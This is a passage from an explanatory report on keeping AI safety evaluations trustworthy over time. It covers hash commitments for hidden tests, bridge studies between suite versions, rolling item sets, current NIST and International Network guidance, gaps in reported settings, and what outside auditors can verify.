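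The stored replies also revealed that Jia had mistakenly used a stricter parser for two Gemini models in the memory test. It had thrown out 25.7% of one model's answers and 3.4% of the other's. Rescoring the same answers with the usual parser raised the first model's recall rate from 33.7% to 43.0% and the second's from 92.2% to 95.4%. Jia left the original results in the table and reported the new ones in the text. Such rules are simple, though a project with one author can follow them more easily than a company with many teams.

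### What a hash proves about a hidden test

SHA-256, the hash function Jia used, turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and even a tiny change to the file produces a very different one. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same full code.

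Suppose an evaluator saves 300 private prompts in a file and posts the file's hash on a public registry on 1 March. A developer releases a model on 20 March. In October, with the prompts still unpublished, the evaluator gives the file to an auditor, who computes its hash and finds that it matches the posted one. The match shows that this exact file existed by 1 March, so nobody can have changed the prompts after the release.

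The registry supplies the date, and the hash only links the file to that date. If a hash first appears together with the results, it shows only that the file hasn't changed since then. Jia's hashes and timestamps come with the published data, so readers have to trust the timestamps unless someone outside the project saw the hashes earlier. The paper prints only the first eight characters of the main plan's hash. There are about 4.3 billion possibilities, so an ordinary computer could adjust the spacing in a different plan until its hash began with the same eight characters, probably within minutes. Posting the full hash on an outside registry beforehand would remove both doubts.

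Someone may be able to work out a short file's contents from its hash. An answer key for 20 yes-or-no questions has only about a million possible versions, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the file is opened.

The hash doesn't show that the test was good, since 300 copies of one prompt could be hashed just as easily. It also doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the test. The developer may already have trained on the prompts, because the file may be much older than its hash. The evaluator may also have prepared other tests. An evaluator could post hashes of 20 suites and publish only the suite with the best result, which would inflate the reported score. If the registry lists every hash under the evaluator's name, readers can at least count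 the 19 suites that were never published.

For dangerous material, the evaluator can hash each prompt with its own random string and publish a hash of the whole list. An auditor can then ask to see a random sample instead of the full set. If the evaluator had secretly replaced 30 of the 300 prompts, a random sample of 30 would include at least one replacement about 96% of the time.

### Bridge studies

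When evaluators change a suite, they can run the same models on the old and new versions to see how much each score moves. This is called a *bridge study* here. METR did this for 14 of the models it had evaluated when it expanded its task suite.

The shift has to be reported for each model, because it can differ widely. In this invented example, each suite has 500 prompts:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Shift |
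|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 84% | −11 |
| B | 90% | 82% | −8 |
| C | 85% | 60% | −25 |

The difference between A's shift and B's could easily be due to chance, since each shift has a margin of error of about 4 points. C's shift is much larger, perhaps because C's filter blocked only the older attacks.

Suppose the provider has withdrawn a fourth model, D, which scored 92% on the old suite, and a new model, E, scores 80% on the new one. Subtracting the average shift of about 15 points from D's score gives 77%, which makes E look slightly safer. But the three measured shifts would put D anywhere from 67% to 84%, and nobody knows which of the three models D resembles. The evaluator should report both scores and say that they can't be compared. If the developer had archived D, running it on the new suite would give a score that could be compared with E's.

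Evaluators can also use a bridge study to revise an old claim fairly. For model A, they could write, "95% on version 1 at release; 84% on version 2, tested in October on the same snapshot."

Evaluators sometimes can't run a full bridge study because they have lost the old prompts or the provider has withdrawn too many models. If the new suite includes some old prompts, they can still compare scores on those, although those prompts are also the most likely to have leaked.

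### Rolling sets of new items

Evaluators can limit leaks by replacing some or all of a test's items every month. A model that finished training in April can't have been trained on a prompt written in May. But May's prompts may be easier or harder than April's, so the same model can score differently on the two sets.

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 new prompts a month and a model's true rate of safe replies is about 80%. Sampling error alone gives each monthly score a standard deviation of 4 points. If differences in difficulty between the monthly sets have a standard deviation of 3 points, the total for each score is 5 points, and the difference between two months' scores has a standard deviation of about 7. The score would have to rise or fall by about 14 points before anyone could be fairly confident that the model had changed.

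Running the old and new models on the same month's prompts removes the difference in difficulty. The evaluator should therefore run a few archived models on each month's prompts alongside the new ones. If the archived models all drop by 6 points in June, June's prompts are probably harder. Outsiders can rerun a commercial model only while the provider keeps serving the same version.

HindsightBench extends its data in a similar way. Jia adds each new month of economic figures to the part of the test that covers the period after a model's knowledge ends. Published results still cover only their original months, and a retest over a longer period gets its own row. This preserves the old results, but two models evaluated a year apart may still have been tested on different months.

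Evaluators can also have an outside body run a hidden test. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a program in July 2026 that runs models on datasets their developers can't see. It begins by testing models that process images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add tasks over time, so overall averages from different years might not be comparable.

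### What current guidance asks for

The US government's main guidance on such tests is a draft called AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

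The International Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and is more specific about records. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented it in July as the Network's first such document. The guidance asks evaluators to keep the full logs of both the tested model and any model that grades it, along with the model version, provider, exact code version, and settings. It also asks them to label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. An evaluator who did this would have most of what the second step requires.

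The Network also wants evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of a test and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. This guards against choosing a set-up that does best by chance, but it can leave small safety tests with too few prompts for a precise score. A fifth of a 300-prompt test is 60 prompts, and a score of 90% on 60 prompts has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The Network acknowledges that the right split depends on the size of the test.

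The guidance does not cover archiving models, publishing hashes of private tests, or rescoring old results after a correction. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders to compare models, but doesn't explain what to do when a grader has been withdrawn or turns out to be wrong. It mainly covers automated capability tests and excludes red-teaming, refusal tests, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These excluded tests make up most of a typical safety suite, although the advice on logs would work for them too.

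*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes a checklist for designers of safety tests, based on ten recommendations. These deal mostly with what a test covers and how it expresses risk, but some also concern changes over time. Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers accept newly discovered attacks from outsiders, add them in numbered versions, and track whether a test is still valid.

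One of their own tables shows why evaluators should publish the numbers behind a score. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users meet harmful replies by multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Printed estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
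| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

The printed estimate for violence can't be right because it is larger than the share of all requests that concern violence. Recalculating the last two rows changes which category looks worst. Readers can find the error only because the paper also gives the refusal rates and the shares.

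### How often evaluators report the details

Most published results come without the details needed to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards each combine facts about a benchmark, a model and a test run. For these cards, they checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for a minimal set of settings: temperature (how random the replies are), the output length limit and, for AI agents, three more details.

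| Missing detail | Share of results |
|---|---|
| At least one of the minimal settings | 96.5% |
| Limit on output length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits for the run (agent tests only) | 100% |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The cards also show that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the required documentation.

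These figures describe only what reached the public databases that the cards draw on. A developer may have recorded a setting internally, or published it in a system card that the software didn't read. The field for whether a model or benchmark is current, withdrawn or superseded is empty in every entry. This is even weaker evidence of developers' habits, because the field relies on voluntary reports to a new system.

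The missing settings make disagreements hard to resolve because readers can't tell whether different organizations tested the same thing. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold.

Even a card with no missing settings may not be enough to date a score. The minimal set for chat models doesn't include the grader's version. The system also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and the dated snapshot "gpt-4-0613" in the paper's example. This helps readers find results, but the undated name has referred to different snapshots over time. If the system merges the two names, it loses the record of which one a score was reported under, and a release-time score depends on that distinction.

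### What the records cost

Text is cheap to store, since ten thousand replies of 1,000 words each take up only about 60 megabytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at a common precision, and storing them costs several hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. Running the model again costs far more, because someone has to keep suitable chips and working software available. A developer could reduce this cost by running an old model for only a few days a year, when evaluators could run all their new tests.

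Archives also carry security risks. A stored copy of a model with strong hacking skills is another target for thieves, and an old version may lack safeguards that the developer added later. Limiting access to a few approved evaluators is safer than leaving every old version open to the public.

Secrecy is harder to avoid for tests of dangerous knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI center and has tested about 30 leading models. Scale keeps the data private so models can't learn the answers, which means people outside the partnership largely have to trust the questions and scoring. A published hash would at least let them confirm later that the questions hadn't changed.

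The biggest weakness of dated records is that developers write most of them themselves. A hash can show that nobody has edited a log since a certain date, but a developer could have left out bad runs before hashing it. Honest developers can also leave gaps by forgetting to log something.

### What outside auditors can check

An auditor's conclusions depend on how much the developer gives them.

| Question | What the auditor needs | What remains uncertain |
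|---|---|---|
| Did the test exist by the stated date? | The file and a hash posted earlier | Whether the test is any good |
| Does the score follow from the replies? | Replies, answer key and grader | Whether the replies are complete |
| Did the released model write the replies? | Access to the archived version | Small differences, because replies vary |
| Did the developer report every planned test? | A plan registered in advance | Tests that were never registered |

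Auditors can do the third check on a small scale. Suppose the developer reports 96% safe replies and the auditor reruns 200 of the prompts. If the claim is correct, about 192 replies should be safe. A result of 180 would be more than four standard errors below that and would need an explanation. A result of 188 could easily occur by chance, so a sample of this size can't confirm a score to within a point or two.

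The auditor also has to know that the archived version is the one the public used. The token probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues used to detect changes could help. An outsider could record the public model's probabilities on release day and later compare them with the archived model's, though running the model on different chips might also change them.

The Network advises evaluators to check first that their results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate if they don't. This is a good way to find a broken set-up. But if evaluators look for mistakes only when the results disagree, their review is again one-sided and favours agreement with the developer.

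Some governments have better access than private auditors. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let US government evaluators test models before release and again after deployment. With both sets of results, the evaluators could run a bridge study whenever their tests changed. But developers often give the evaluators versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions are useful for measuring dangerous skills, but their scores don't reflect the system the public gets.

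None of these checks will reliably reveal a test that a developer ran but never recorded. Billing records might help, since every run uses computing time. Jia logs the cost of each call to a model and checks that the number of calls matches the number the plan requires, so an extra run within a logged period would cause a mismatch. The log is incomplete, though, because Jia tested one of the commercial models before the logging began.
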